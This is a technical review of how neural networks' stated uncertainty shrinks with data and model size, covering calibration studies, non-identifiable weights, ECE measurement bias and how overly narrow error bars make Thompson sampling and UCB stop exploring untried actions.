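If a large network contains an ensemble, it should be possible to extract it. Kirsch selected ten overlapping sub-networks from one wide MNIST network, using an objective that rewarded low loss and variety among the sub-networks. They disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained wide networks, but the search may have created some of this disagreement by rewarding variety. The sub-networks were also worse than the original network at detecting images of clothing when Kirsch scored both by the entropy of their predictions.

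For large vision models, Kirsch used a method with no such search. These models usually divide an image into tiles and average the results, so Kirsch removed the averaging step and treated the tiles as separate predictors. For ResNet-152 on a harder version of the ImageNet test, the tiles' disagreement was a better guide to which answers to reject than the original model's entropy. For ResNeXt-101, a related model, it was a slightly worse guide to accuracy. Calibration error was generally worse. Tiles can also disagree because one shows a dog and another shows grass, which has nothing to do with how much the model has learned. Kirsch calls the results "mixed but promising" and says they don't establish that implicit ensembling causes the collapse.

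### Larger models also make smaller errors

Falling disagreement is a problem only if error falls more slowly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared disagreement and error for public language models from several families, using web text from August 2026 to reduce overlap with the training data. Disagreement fell in proportion to the number of parameters raised to a power between −0.12 and −0.20. The part of the error that disagreement does not reveal fell faster in every family they fitted.

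In one family of models trained on the same web data, the exponents were −0.16 for disagreement and −0.24 for invisible error. A model with 100 times as many parameters would then have about half the disagreement and a third of the invisible error. By this measure, ensembles of larger language models are less overconfident, even though their stated uncertainty is lower. The size of the improvement depends on an estimate of how unpredictable text is, and it is small under some plausible estimates.

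This seems to conflict with the MNIST table, where uncertainty fell much faster than the error rate. However, the MNIST error rate counts only wrong top choices, while the language-model comparison uses the whole predicted distribution. Nearly every network in the MNIST table was also already close to its best accuracy, so widening it could remove little error, while larger language models were still improving substantially. Overconfidence is more likely to grow when a network is enlarged past the point where it learns anything more.

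Training the networks to disagree doesn't help much. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a penalty for agreement, disagreement rose at every model size, but the individual models got worse, which largely cancelled the gain in the ensemble's loss. Most of the extra measured uncertainty was error that the penalty had introduced.

### Weights that the data cannot determine

The classical $1/N$ guarantee fails for neural networks partly because different weights can compute the same function, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Statisticians call such weights non-identifiable.

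Rügamer (2026) works this out in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* for networks with one hidden layer whose units output $\max(0, z)$. Exchanging two units changes the list of weights but not the predictions. A network with spare units can also split one unit's contribution between several. Suppose a unit has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2, so it contributes $6\max(0,x)$. Two units with incoming weight $3/\sqrt2$ and outgoing weight $2/\sqrt2$ contribute $3\max(0,x)$ each, for the same total. The sum of the squared weights is 13 in both cases, so the usual penalty on large weights doesn't favour either version. The split can also be unequal, which gives a continuous range of equivalent solutions.

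With unlimited data, the posterior over the weights therefore stays spread out while the variance of the predictions goes to zero. Rügamer confirmed this using networks of 5 to 40 hidden units and between 64 and 16,384 observations generated by a true network with five hidden units. When the fitted network also had five, the total variance of the weights stayed constant as the data grew, but the variance within any single arrangement of the units vanished.

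So a wide posterior over weights doesn't prevent overconfident predictions. Rügamer's networks could represent the truth exactly, so their shrinking predictive variance was correct. But a misspecified network's predictions can become just as certain, and the remaining uncertainty about its weights won't widen the error bars on those predictions.

Some weight settings fit the training data equally well but make different predictions elsewhere. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) made these cases exactly computable by restricting the hidden weights to a finite list of candidates. Each candidate gives a model with a Bayesian last layer, and the full prediction is an average of these models' predictions, weighted by how well each model explains the data.

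With ten input variables, up to 98% of the 200,000 random candidates contributed significantly to the predictions for some sizes of network and training set. With 100 or 1,000 inputs, a single candidate often dominated when the training set was about as large as the last layer. The region dominated by a few candidates expanded as networks and training sets grew, and predictions with fewer contributors tended to have less variance. These results suggest that uncertainty shrinks with data, though 200,000 random candidates cover less of the possible weights as networks get larger.

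Fisher and Marzouk therefore also constructed candidates that all fit the training data equally well, and still found clearly different predictions for new inputs. The variance of the full prediction grew when they increased the number of observations, the number of input variables and the width of the network in proportion, so a Laplace approximation or a Bayesian last layer built around any one of these candidates would have understated the uncertainty.

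Their prior put all its weight on the constructed candidates, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary prior would behave the same way. Fisher and Marzouk point out that the wider distribution isn't necessarily better calibrated either. The result does show why "more data" is ambiguous when engineers also enlarge the network. Ten times as many observations of a fixed function can determine what a small network predicts, but a network that has also grown tenfold may still fit those observations equally well in many ways.

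## What calibration studies find as training sets grow

Many more studies compare a single network's accuracy with its confidence, the probability it gives to its top answer. Several find that more data reduces overconfidence, most clearly when the amount of training stays fixed. But engineers usually train for longer when they have more data, and longer training can raise confidence faster than accuracy.

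### Confidence keeps rising after accuracy stops

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Chuan Guo, Geoff Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) drew attention to overconfidence in neural networks. In one of its examples, quoted in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021), an image classifier had an average confidence of 87% on CIFAR-100 but an accuracy of 72%. Deeper and wider networks were more overconfident, even when they were more accurate.

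The usual training loss explains part of this. The loss on each example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct class. Raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. A network that already classifies every training image correctly can therefore keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores, which doesn't change its answers. On a new image that it gets wrong, the same scaling makes it more confident in the wrong class.

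Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020), in *Small Data, Big Decisions*, trained image classifiers on subsets of ImageNet, using the same number of updates for every subset. A network given the full set was trained on each photograph about 50 times, while one given 2,300 photographs was trained on each about 28,000 times. On small subsets, networks could memorise the training images within a few thousand updates. After that, their error rate on new photographs stayed roughly flat, but their loss rose because they were becoming too confident. Dividing the networks' scores by a constant fitted on held-out data corrected the overconfidence. So when the number of updates is fixed, smaller training sets produce more overconfident networks.

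### More data narrows the gap between training and test

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, split the calibration error on new data into two parts:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \le \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \bigl|\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}\bigr| .$$

The inequality is trivial, but two regularities that Carrell and colleagues found in their experiments make it useful. Networks were almost perfectly calibrated on their training data, even when they still made many mistakes on it. The difference between test and training ECE was also no larger than the difference between test and training error rates. If both hold, a network with about the same error rate on new data as on its training data must be well calibrated on the new data too. More training data usually narrows the gap between the two error rates.

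Carrell and colleagues measured calibration in networks trained on synthetic photographs of cars and trucks. One network trained on the same 10,000 images for 100 passes. Early on it was well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.05, although its error rate on new images was above 20%. With more passes, it became both more accurate and more overconfident. By the end it put most of its predictions in the highest confidence bin, and its test ECE was close to its test error rate. Another network got 10,000 fresh images on each pass, a million in total, and its ECE stayed at or below about 0.05. They also trained eight networks for 100 passes each, on sets of 500 to 10,000 images. Error and ECE both fell as the sets grew.

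That last result is less reassuring than it looks, because ECE measures the difference between confidence and accuracy, not their ratio. If a network has memorised its training set and is almost 100% confident about everything, its ECE is about equal to its error rate. If more data cuts the error rate from 20% to 5%, the ECE falls from about 0.20 to about 0.05, but the network still expresses almost no doubt. ECE can therefore fall even when stated doubt falls as fast as error, or faster.

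In *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics*, Mohammadzadeh, Prachaseree and Lejeune (2022) found a similar improvement in networks that predicted whether a column made of stiffer and softer segments would buckle under compression. For ensembles of ten networks, both error and ECE fell as the training set grew from 200 to 10,000 simulated columns, and the correlation between them was 0.98, 0.73 and 0.98 on three data sets. The correlation was weaker for individual networks, at 0.85, 0.61 and 0.66, because these varied more from one training run to the next.

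The labels came from a deterministic simulation, so full confidence would be justified for a network that learned the physics perfectly. Clicks and diagnoses are partly random, so a network that memorises its training labels will be overconfident when predicting them.

### Logistic regression is overconfident by about $d/n$

Large networks can memorise their data, but overconfidence doesn't require memorisation. Bai and colleagues proved that plain logistic regression is overconfident even when the model is correct and observations far outnumber its $d$ weights. Their theorem assumes normally distributed inputs and no penalty on large weights, and lets $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion. For predictions $p$ above 0.5,

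$$p - \Pr(\text{event} \mid \text{prediction} = p) \;\approx\; C_p\,\frac{d}{n}, \qquad C_p > 0 .$$

Estimation errors make the fitted $d$-dimensional weight vector too long on average and turn it slightly away from the true direction. The extra length pushes predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1. The error in direction makes the predictions less informative, so the events are less certain than predicted.

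If the true arrow has length 1, as in their simulations, $C_p$ is about 1.3 for $p = 0.9$. With 100 weights, events predicted at 90% would happen about 88.7% of the time after training on 10,000 observations, and about 89.9% of the time after 100,000. This overconfidence shrinks as $1/n$, faster than the typical error in the fitted weights, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. This cause therefore soon becomes negligible for a last layer of fixed size, but it doesn't shrink if engineers add weights in proportion to the data.

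The theorem doesn't cover misspecified models, but Bai and colleagues ran one relevant experiment. They fitted logistic regression to 25,000 small photographs in five classes, using the 3,072 pixel values as inputs, and found it overconfident. When they replaced the true labels with labels drawn at random from the fitted model, which made the model correct by construction, the overconfidence got worse. Misspecification was therefore not the main cause of average overconfidence in this experiment.

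In *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022), logistic regression without a penalty on large weights was overconfident in every case shown, especially with few observations per weight. With a penalty, the model became underconfident as the penalty grew. Whether extra data raises or lowers confidence relative to accuracy therefore depends partly on the strength of the penalty, which the analyst chooses.

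### Separating more data from longer training

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) compared 180 image classifiers and found that some of the newest and most accurate families were among the best calibrated. This is evidence against the idea that more accurate networks are generally worse calibrated.

They also varied the data used for pretraining, the first stage of training, before fine-tuning every network on ImageNet. For one network, pretraining on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images gave ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. For a larger network, the ECEs were 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236. More pretraining data made the networks more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration.

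Two features of the design limit what this shows. Minderer and colleagues measured those ECEs after rescaling each network's scores on held-out photographs, which removes most of any general overconfidence, though they saw no consistent effect before rescaling either. The last stage of training also used the same ImageNet photographs every time, so the amount of data for the actual task never changed.

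In one comparison, longer pretraining reduced a network's error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028. Minderer and colleagues still judged the longer-trained network better for a system that passes doubtful cases to a person, because the gain from its higher accuracy outweighed the harm from its worse calibration.

In November 2026, Khan and Misri's *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* separated the effect of training set size from that of the number of updates more directly. They fine-tuned a network of about 395 million weights that reads a message, such as a support ticket, and picks one of several named options. They trained it on sets of 143 to 2,818 messages and tested it on 1,065 others. Each network normally made four passes through its data, so larger sets got more updates, from 12 for the smallest to 160 for the largest. For two of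 the smaller sets, they also trained a network for about 160 updates.

| Training messages | Error rate, four passes | ECE, four passes | ECE, about 160 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 25.7% | 6.7% | 20.6% |
| 564 | 20.2% | 4.1% | 13.1% |
| 2,818 | 13.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

With four passes, ECE showed no clear trend. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 4.8 points with 143 messages and by 6.6 points with all of them, but Khan and Misri note that repeated runs differ by about as much.

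The ratio of the network's error rate to its average stated doubt (100% minus its confidence) grew more than the difference between them. With 143 messages, the network was wrong 25.7% of the time and its stated doubt averaged 20.9%. With all the messages, the figures were 13.1% and 6.5%. The error rate roughly halved while stated doubt fell by more than two thirds, so the error rate went from 1.2 times the stated doubt to 2.0 times.

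The last column of the table suggests that the data didn't cause the miscalibration. Training on twenty times as many messages, with the number of updates held at about 160, cut the ECE by two thirds. Training on the same 143 messages for 54 passes instead of four tripled it. Under the ordinary recipe, the two effects roughly cancelled out. Khan and Misri ran each long version only once, but these differences are much larger than the ones under the ordinary recipe.

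Wrong labels had the opposite effect. When Khan and Misri replaced 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones, average confidence fell to 12.3 points below accuracy. A company that enlarges its training set with cheaper, less reliable labels may therefore see confidence fall for reasons that have nothing to do with the number of examples. (Part of the drop may come from the final rescaling step, which also used the corrupted labels.)

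### Language models, before and after fine-tuning

A language model's pretraining resembles the condition with fresh images, since most of the text is new to the model. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested copies of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights, saved between 256 and 143,000 updates into its pretraining. ECE for predicting the next piece of text fell very early and then stayed low while accuracy continued to improve. The model also became better calibrated at completing the names of people and places.

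Its results on multiple-choice exam questions are harder to interpret. Accuracy stayed close to guessing while ECE mostly improved, so the model seems to have become less confident about questions it couldn't answer. ECE rose again at the last checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues suggest overfitting as the cause, but Pythia has no later checkpoints that could confirm it.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation for good calibration after pretraining. Suppose a model gives one answer to certain questions a 70% probability, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability would reduce the training loss, and pretraining should find this improvement if the model can easily recognise those questions before it starts to answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no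 such improvement remains. They assume that pretraining finds the easy improvements, and they support this assumption with experiments.

Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question, grouped the ones that meant the same thing, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. This measured confidence in an answer rather than in its exact wording. Pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated at almost every size from 0.5 to 72 billion weights. Calibration error also had no visible correlation with accuracy, which the researchers used as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't publish the amount of training data. This is indirect evidence about data, since a model can be more accurate for other reasons.

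Calibration improves less for longer outputs. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares the randomness of a model's own text with the model's loss on human text. The gap between them grows as the text gets longer, and this error accumulated at nearly the same rate in models with 70 billion weights as in models with 0.5 billion.

Training after pretraining often undoes a model's good calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model: the pretrained version, one fine-tuned on example answers, and one further trained to prefer answers that people or other models had rated higher. The preference-trained version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. Their theory doesn't guarantee calibration after preference training, which uses a different loss. Zhu and colleagues partly disagree. They found that fine-tuning on example instructions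 worsened calibration and that later reinforcement learning from human ratings roughly preserved it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the miscalibration to both stages, and adds that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

The amount of fine-tuning data has no simple effect on confidence measures. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined 216 combinations of model, task and confidence measure. Fine-tuning made the measure worse at ranking good answers above bad ones in 112 cases and better in 104. Varying the number of examples from 100 to 2,000 changed the results considerably. The study scored the measures only on ranking, so it would not detect a model that became uniformly too confident. *Learning Shortcuts* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) cites earlier work in which language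 models grew more confident during training whether or not their predictions were right.

### Small test sets inflate calibration error

Even a perfectly calibrated model gets an ECE above zero on a finite test set. If a bin contains 100 predictions at 90% confidence, the number of correct ones will rarely be exactly 90, and ECE counts a deviation in either direction as an error. With $n_b$ of the $n$ test predictions in bin $b$, all at confidence $p_b$, a perfectly calibrated model can expect a measured ECE of roughly

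$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\sqrt{\frac{2\,p_b(1-p_b)}{\pi\, n_b}} .$$

Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, use an approximation to show that the expected estimate of calibration error lies above the true value and falls as the test set grows, fastest for well-calibrated models. A study that enlarges its test set along with its training set could therefore report an improvement in calibration that comes only from the larger test set.

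Keeping the test set the same size doesn't fully solve the problem, because the bias also depends on accuracy. Take perfectly calibrated models tested on 1,000 examples, with 100 in each of ten bins and about the same confidence throughout:

| Accuracy and confidence | Measured ECE to expect |
|---|---|
| 75% | 3.5% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 98% | 1.1% |

If more training data moved a model from the first row to the last, its measured ECE would fall by two thirds even though the model was perfectly calibrated throughout.

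Minderer and colleagues found that this bias could reverse a conclusion. For one family of networks, ECE rose or fell as the error rate increased, depending on the number of bins. Their main results used about 40,000 photographs in 100 bins, or 400 per bin. By the formula above, a perfectly calibrated network with 80% accuracy could then have an ECE as high as 0.016. Much of the 0.0185 they measured at all three pretraining sizes may therefore be sampling noise, which would make small changes in calibration hard to detect.

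ECE can also be too low. If half the predictions in a bin are overconfident and the other half are equally underconfident, the errors cancel. Using more bins reduces this cancellation but makes the first problem worse.

### Good average calibration and untried actions

For a website that predicts clicks, a calibration test compares predicted click rates with actual ones, so it tests the prediction $\mu(x)$ but not the epistemic uncertainty $s(x)$. Two models that both predict a click rate of 0.05, one with a standard deviation of 0.001 and the other with 0.02, get the same ECE, even though the UCB rule would give the second a much larger exploration bonus.

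Even as a test of $\mu(x)$, ECE barely changes when the prediction for a rarely shown article is wrong. Suppose the website shows an article to one visitor in 10,000, and the model predicts a click rate of 0.02 when the true rate is 0.05. The error adds at most 0.0001 × 0.03 = 0.000003 to the ECE. With a million test visits in ten equal bins and a typical click rate of 0.05, the sampling noise in ECE is about 0.0005, well over 100 times larger.

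The regularities that Carrell and colleagues found also concern averages, so they don't help with such an article either. The straight line fitted to a curve does almost equally well on training data and new data, so by their argument it should be well calibrated. It is well calibrated on average, even though its epistemic uncertainty at $x = 1$ is far too small.

Tests on altered inputs come closer to the case of an untried action. Minderer and colleagues tested their classifiers on photographs with added blur, noise and other distortions. Most of the networks were slightly overconfident on ordinary photographs and became more so as the distortions grew stronger. Larger networks and some newer designs stayed better calibrated. But these tests still used labeled pictures of familiar objects, and a website has no such labels for an article it has stopped showing.

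## How too little stated uncertainty stops exploration

Once a website stops showing an article, it collects no more data on that article. Whether it shows the article again then depends on how much uncertainty the model still assigns to it.

### One misjudged action

Suppose the site must choose between two articles, A and B. It has shown A so often that A's click rate, 0.50, is known. The model predicts 0.45 for B, but B's true rate is 0.60, so showing A instead of B loses an average of 0.10 clicks per round.

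With a normal posterior, Thompson sampling shows B when its draw for B exceeds 0.50. UCB with a multiplier of 2 shows B when 0.45 plus twice the stated standard deviation exceeds 0.50.

| Stated deviation for B | Chance that Thompson sampling tries B | Average wait for the first try | UCB score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 31% | 3 rounds | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | 16% | 6 rounds | 0.55 |
| 0.02 | 0.6% | 160 rounds | 0.49 |
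| 0.01 | 0.00003% | 3.5 million rounds | 0.47 |

The prediction is off by 0.15 in every row. That is 1.5 stated deviations in the first row, which is an ordinary miss, but 15 in the last. Making the deviation ten times smaller cuts B's chance of being chosen about a million-fold, because the gap of 0.05 between the two predictions grows from half a deviation to five. UCB instead stops trying B altogether once the deviation falls below 0.025, because B's score is then under 0.50.

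A single try wouldn't correct B's estimate either. Clicks are yes-or-no outcomes with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a stated standard deviation of $s$ carries as much weight as $0.25/s^2$ past observations. If $s$ is 0.10, that weight is 25 observations, and about 13 tries of B would raise its estimate to 0.50. The same correction would take about 1,250 tries if $s$ is 0.01, because the weight is then 2,500 observations.

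Overconfidence loses far fewer clicks when the model overestimates B. Suppose it predicts 0.65 for B, with a deviation of 0.01, and the true rate is 0.40. Both rules show B, and the clicks gradually correct the estimate. It falls to 0.50 after about 3,750 tries, with roughly 375 clicks lost. In the pessimistic case, Thompson sampling loses about 350,000 clicks before it first tries B.

Narrow error bars avoid a small loss when the model's estimate is right. If B's rate really is 0.45, UCB starting from a deviation of 0.10 tries B about 375 times before it stops choosing it, and loses 19 clicks. Starting from 0.01, it never tries B and loses nothing. But if B's rate is 0.60, UCB with the same narrow error bar loses 100,000 clicks per million rounds.

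### How data on A can shrink the uncertainty about B

A model's uncertainty about B can shrink this far without any observations of B. In a joint model, one regression covers all the actions, and each observation of A adds $\phi_A\phi_A^\top/\sigma^2$ to the precision matrix, where $\phi_A$ is A's feature vector. This narrows the posterior in every direction that B's features share with A's.

Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the stated deviations for the two actions, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them in the model's posterior. After $n$ further observations of A, B's variance is

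$$s_B^2\left[1 - \rho^2\,\frac{s_A^2}{s_A^2 + \sigma^2/n}\right].$$

As $n$ grows, B's stated deviation falls towards $s_B\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. If it starts at 0.10, its limit is 0.087 when the correlation $\rho$ is 0.5, 0.044 when it is 0.9, and 0.010 when it is 0.995. If every weight has an independent prior of equal width, the starting correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two feature vectors, so a correlation of 0.995 means they are less than six degrees apart.

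This sharing is the reason for using a joint model, since the site shouldn't have to learn about B from scratch if the two articles are alike. But B's error bar becomes too small when B differs from A in a way the features don't record, and feature collapse pushes the correlation towards 1.

Data from one action can remove only part of B's uncertainty, but a site has thousands of actions, and their combined data may cover every direction. The features-over-observations law then applies, where $N$ is the total number of observations across all actions. With 100 features and noise of 0.5, the typical stated deviation falls to 0.01 after 250,000 observations and keeps falling as more data arrives.

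Thompson sampling can stop exploring permanently when overconfidence grows with the data, whereas a fixed amount of overconfidence only delays exploration. If B's deviation stayed at 0.01, the algorithm would try B after 3.5 million rounds on average. If the deviation instead keeps shrinking as $1/\sqrt{N}$, with one new observation per round, while B's estimate stays at 0.45, the chance of trying B falls roughly exponentially in $N$. The chances in all future rounds then add up to only about 0.006, so the probability that the site never shows B again is more than 99%.

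Riquelme and colleagues avoided this sharing in the Bayesian last layers they tested. Each action had its own regression on the network's features, with its own weights and noise estimate, so observations of A added nothing to B's precision. If 400 of the site's million observations are of B, the typical deviation for B is 0.25 with separate regressions, compared with 0.005 in the joint model. But 0.25 is too wide to be much use for predicting a click rate, and a company with millions of items can't wait to collect enough data on each one. The separation is also incomplete, because data on A still help to retrain the network, which changes the features that B's regression uses.

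### The data that would expose the mistake

In ordinary supervised learning, the data are fixed before the posterior is computed, so an evaluator can judge an approximate posterior by its distance from the exact one on the same data. Riquelme and colleagues point out that in a bandit problem, the learner also uses its approximate posterior to choose what to observe next. The better comparison is therefore with the posterior that a learner using exact inference would have reached by collecting its own data. They found this comparison hard to formalise, because learners that make different choices collect data on different actions.

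Riquelme and colleagues illustrated the feedback loop between a learner's uncertainty estimates and the data it collects, using six actions, 20 context variables and truly linear rewards. After 500 rounds, two runs of Thompson sampling with the exact posterior largely agreed. They differed most on actions that had few observations because they were best for only a few contexts. A learner that ignored the correlations between weights disagreed more with the exact learner than the two exact runs did with each other. The disagreement shrank when the same approximation was applied to data the exact learner had collected, which shows that much of it had come from the choice of data.

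The two-article site shows how misleading the log can be. After a million rounds with a stated deviation of 0.01, Thompson sampling has about a million observations of A and most likely none of B. Its predictions match the log almost perfectly, yet it has lost 100,000 clicks by showing A instead of B. If the site had assigned the articles at random, half a million observations of B would have outweighed the 2,500 that the stated deviation was equivalent to, and the estimate for B would be 0.599.

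### Priors that keep Thompson sampling on the safe action

Theorists describe this kind of failure by how fast regret grows. A good algorithm's regret over $T$ rounds typically grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, so its average loss per round goes to zero. An algorithm with linear regret, which grows in proportion to $T$, keeps losing about as much per round as it did at the start.

Zhang (2021), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a very simple example for Thompson sampling. There are two actions and $M$ candidate models with equal prior probability. Every model agrees that the safe action pays 0.5. In the true model the other action pays 1, and in all the rest it pays at most 0.4. Thompson sampling therefore picks the safe action unless it happens to draw the true model. Observing a reward from the safe action can't help, because all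 the models predict the same value for it, so the posterior doesn't move until the first try of the other action. The regret over $T$ rounds is at least

$$0.5\,T\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^{T}.$$

With 10,000 models, the first try takes 10,000 rounds on average and costs about 5,000 in lost reward.

This prior is pessimistic, but it isn't necessarily wrong. If a company faced a long series of such problems, and each of the 10,000 models were equally likely to be the true one, the high-loss case would come up once in 10,000 problems and add only 0.5 to the average loss per problem. The loss becomes serious when good actions are more common than the prior implies.

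Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, bound that loss. Let $\epsilon$ be the total-variation distance between the true prior and the one the learner uses, meaning the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. If rewards average between 0 and 1, using the wrong prior costs Thompson sampling at most

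$$2H^2\epsilon$$

over $H$ rounds. One factor of $H$ reflects how many choices the wrong prior can change, and the other how many rounds of reward those changes can affect. For a news site that makes ten recommendations to a new visitor, with $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 2 clicks out of a possible 10. Beyond 50 rounds it exceeds the total reward available and no longer says anything. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

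Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, measure the difference between priors by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and prove a bound whose penalty per round doesn't depend on the horizon. With ten actions and a divergence of 0.002 for each, the penalty is at most 0.1 per round. They also construct a case in which the loss per round stays constant, so a better proof couldn't remove the penalty entirely.

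These results are compatible with older theorems, which guarantee that Thompson sampling eventually finds the best action if the prior gives the truth some weight. Cai and colleagues explain that the older theorems keep the problem fixed as the number of rounds grows, while the worst-case results allow a harder problem for each longer horizon. For instance, Zhang's example could have as many models as there are rounds.

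With many weights, regret can stay linear beyond any practical horizon, even on a fixed problem. *On Frequentist Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (2020) constructs linear problems with $d$ weights where this lasts for a time exponential in $d$. The learner errs only in assuming the wrong noise or prior distribution, and the examples work even if the real noise is smaller than it assumes. A rough calculation suggests why the time is so long. If each of the $d$ weights is off by one stated deviation, the errors can add up to $\sqrt d$ deviations in the direction that separates two actions. With 25 weights that is five deviations, which a random draw exceeds about 3 times in 10 million (last row of the first table). With 100 weights it is ten deviations, and the chance is about 1 in $10^{23}$. Mallick (2026) notes in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized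 Linear Thompson Sampling* that existing proofs of near-optimal regret avoid the problem by widening the posterior.

### Posteriors that are almost right

Neural networks rarely allow an exact posterior, so Thompson sampling usually has to use an approximation. In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) prove that even a small, constant error in the approximation can cause linear regret, through either too little exploration or too much, depending on how one measures the error.

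The KL divergence between an exact posterior $P$ and an approximation $Q$ depends on their order. $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$ averages over models according to their probability under $Q$, so it gives little weight to plausible models that $Q$ has dropped. Suppose $P$ gives action B a 1% chance of being the best, and $Q$ deletes every model in which B is best. The divergence is $-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01. Thompson sampling with $Q$ never tries B, so it collects no data on B. If the exact probability stays near 1%, the divergence stays near 0.01 while the regret grows without limit.

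Variational inference, a popular way to approximate the posterior of a network, minimises this version of the divergence. Riquelme and colleagues mention the common criticism that it underestimates uncertainty and could therefore explore too little. For two normal distributions with the same mean, where the approximation's deviation is $k$ times too small, the two versions are

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P) = \ln k - \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2k^2}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P,Q) = \frac{k^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2} - \ln k .$$

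Suppose the stated and correct distributions are Gaussians with the same mean. When the stated error bar is ten times too narrow, KL(stated ‖ correct) is 1.8 nats and KL(correct ‖ stated) is 47 nats. When it is 100 times too narrow, the first rises only to 4.1 nats, while the second rises to about 5,000.

Keeping the second version small isn't enough either, as Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022) show in *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems*. Their counterexample for Thompson sampling has two actions with yes-or-no rewards. It moves a small part of the better action's posterior probability, say 1%, to low values. The divergence is then at most about 0.01, but in a constant share of rounds the algorithm draws one of those low values and picks the worse action.

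The second counterexample concerns Bayesian UCB, which ranks actions by a high quantile of the posterior and raises the quantile level over time, to roughly $1 - 1/t$ in round $t$. The approximation moves 1% of the worse action's probability to high values. After round 100, the worse action's quantile falls inside that 1%, and the algorithm chooses the worse action in every later round.

Both of these approximations fail because they leave a little probability where the exact posterior would have removed it. Neither is overconfident in the way B's error bar was, so although they prove that a small divergence gives no guarantee, they aren't evidence that narrow error bars are harmful.

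The positive result of Huang and colleagues is more informative about overconfidence. They show that a modified Bayesian UCB has regret of roughly $\sqrt T$ if both versions of the divergence stay below some constant, however large. By the formula above, an error bar that is always ten times too narrow meets this condition, but one whose overconfidence grows as $\sqrt N$ doesn't, because $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$ then grows in proportion to $N$. The theorem covers only yes-or-no rewards with a separate posterior for each action, but it separates constant from growing overconfidence, as the calculation for article B does.

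### One action that breaks the pattern

While the results so far concern the prior or the posterior, *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) concerns errors in the features. When rewards are truly linear in $d$ features, the best possible regret over $T$ rounds is of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. The paper shows that for any algorithm achieving this, there is a problem where only one action departs from the linear pattern, yet the algorithm's regret grows linearly with $T$.

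The proof is a counting argument. Suppose there are a million rounds and 1,001 actions whose rewards fit the linear model exactly. The best action has an average reward of 0.5, and the others 0.2. If the algorithm's regret is at most 3,000, it can try the other actions only 10,000 times in total, so at least one of them gets no more than ten tries on average. Now suppose that action's average reward is 0.8 instead. The algorithm behaves the same until it tries the action, and with so few tries there is some chance that the outcomes look as poor as before. In that case it keeps choosing the action that was originally best and gets 0.3 less reward per round than it could. The chance may be small, but it doesn't shrink as the number of rounds $T$ grows, provided that the number of actions grows as $\sqrt T$.

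That last condition limits the theorem, because with a fixed number of actions, an algorithm has room for more and more tries of each one as time passes. The argument also applies whether or not the algorithm computes error bars. Any method that reduces the number of tries by assuming the linear pattern holds will miss some exceptions to it. UCB and Thompson sampling reduce tries this way when a joint model gives an untried action a narrow error bar.

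### Wrong values that still give the right choice

A model can be very overconfident and still choose well, because its choice depends only on which action it ranks first. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) works out when this happens. In its simplest example, two actions have rewards of 20 and 18, but the model represents them as $3\theta$ and $\theta$, where $\theta$ is a single unknown weight. Fitting $\theta$ to data on the first action alone gives about 6.7, fitting it to data on the second alone gives 18, and any mixture gives a value in between. These values are all positive, so the model always ranks the first action, which is the better one, above the second.

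The learner's predicted values are badly wrong. If it has data on only the first action, it predicts 6.7 for the second, which is off by 11.3. With noise of 1 and 10,000 observations, the stated standard deviation of that prediction is 0.0033. The error is therefore about 3,400 standard deviations, but it doesn't reduce the learner's reward.

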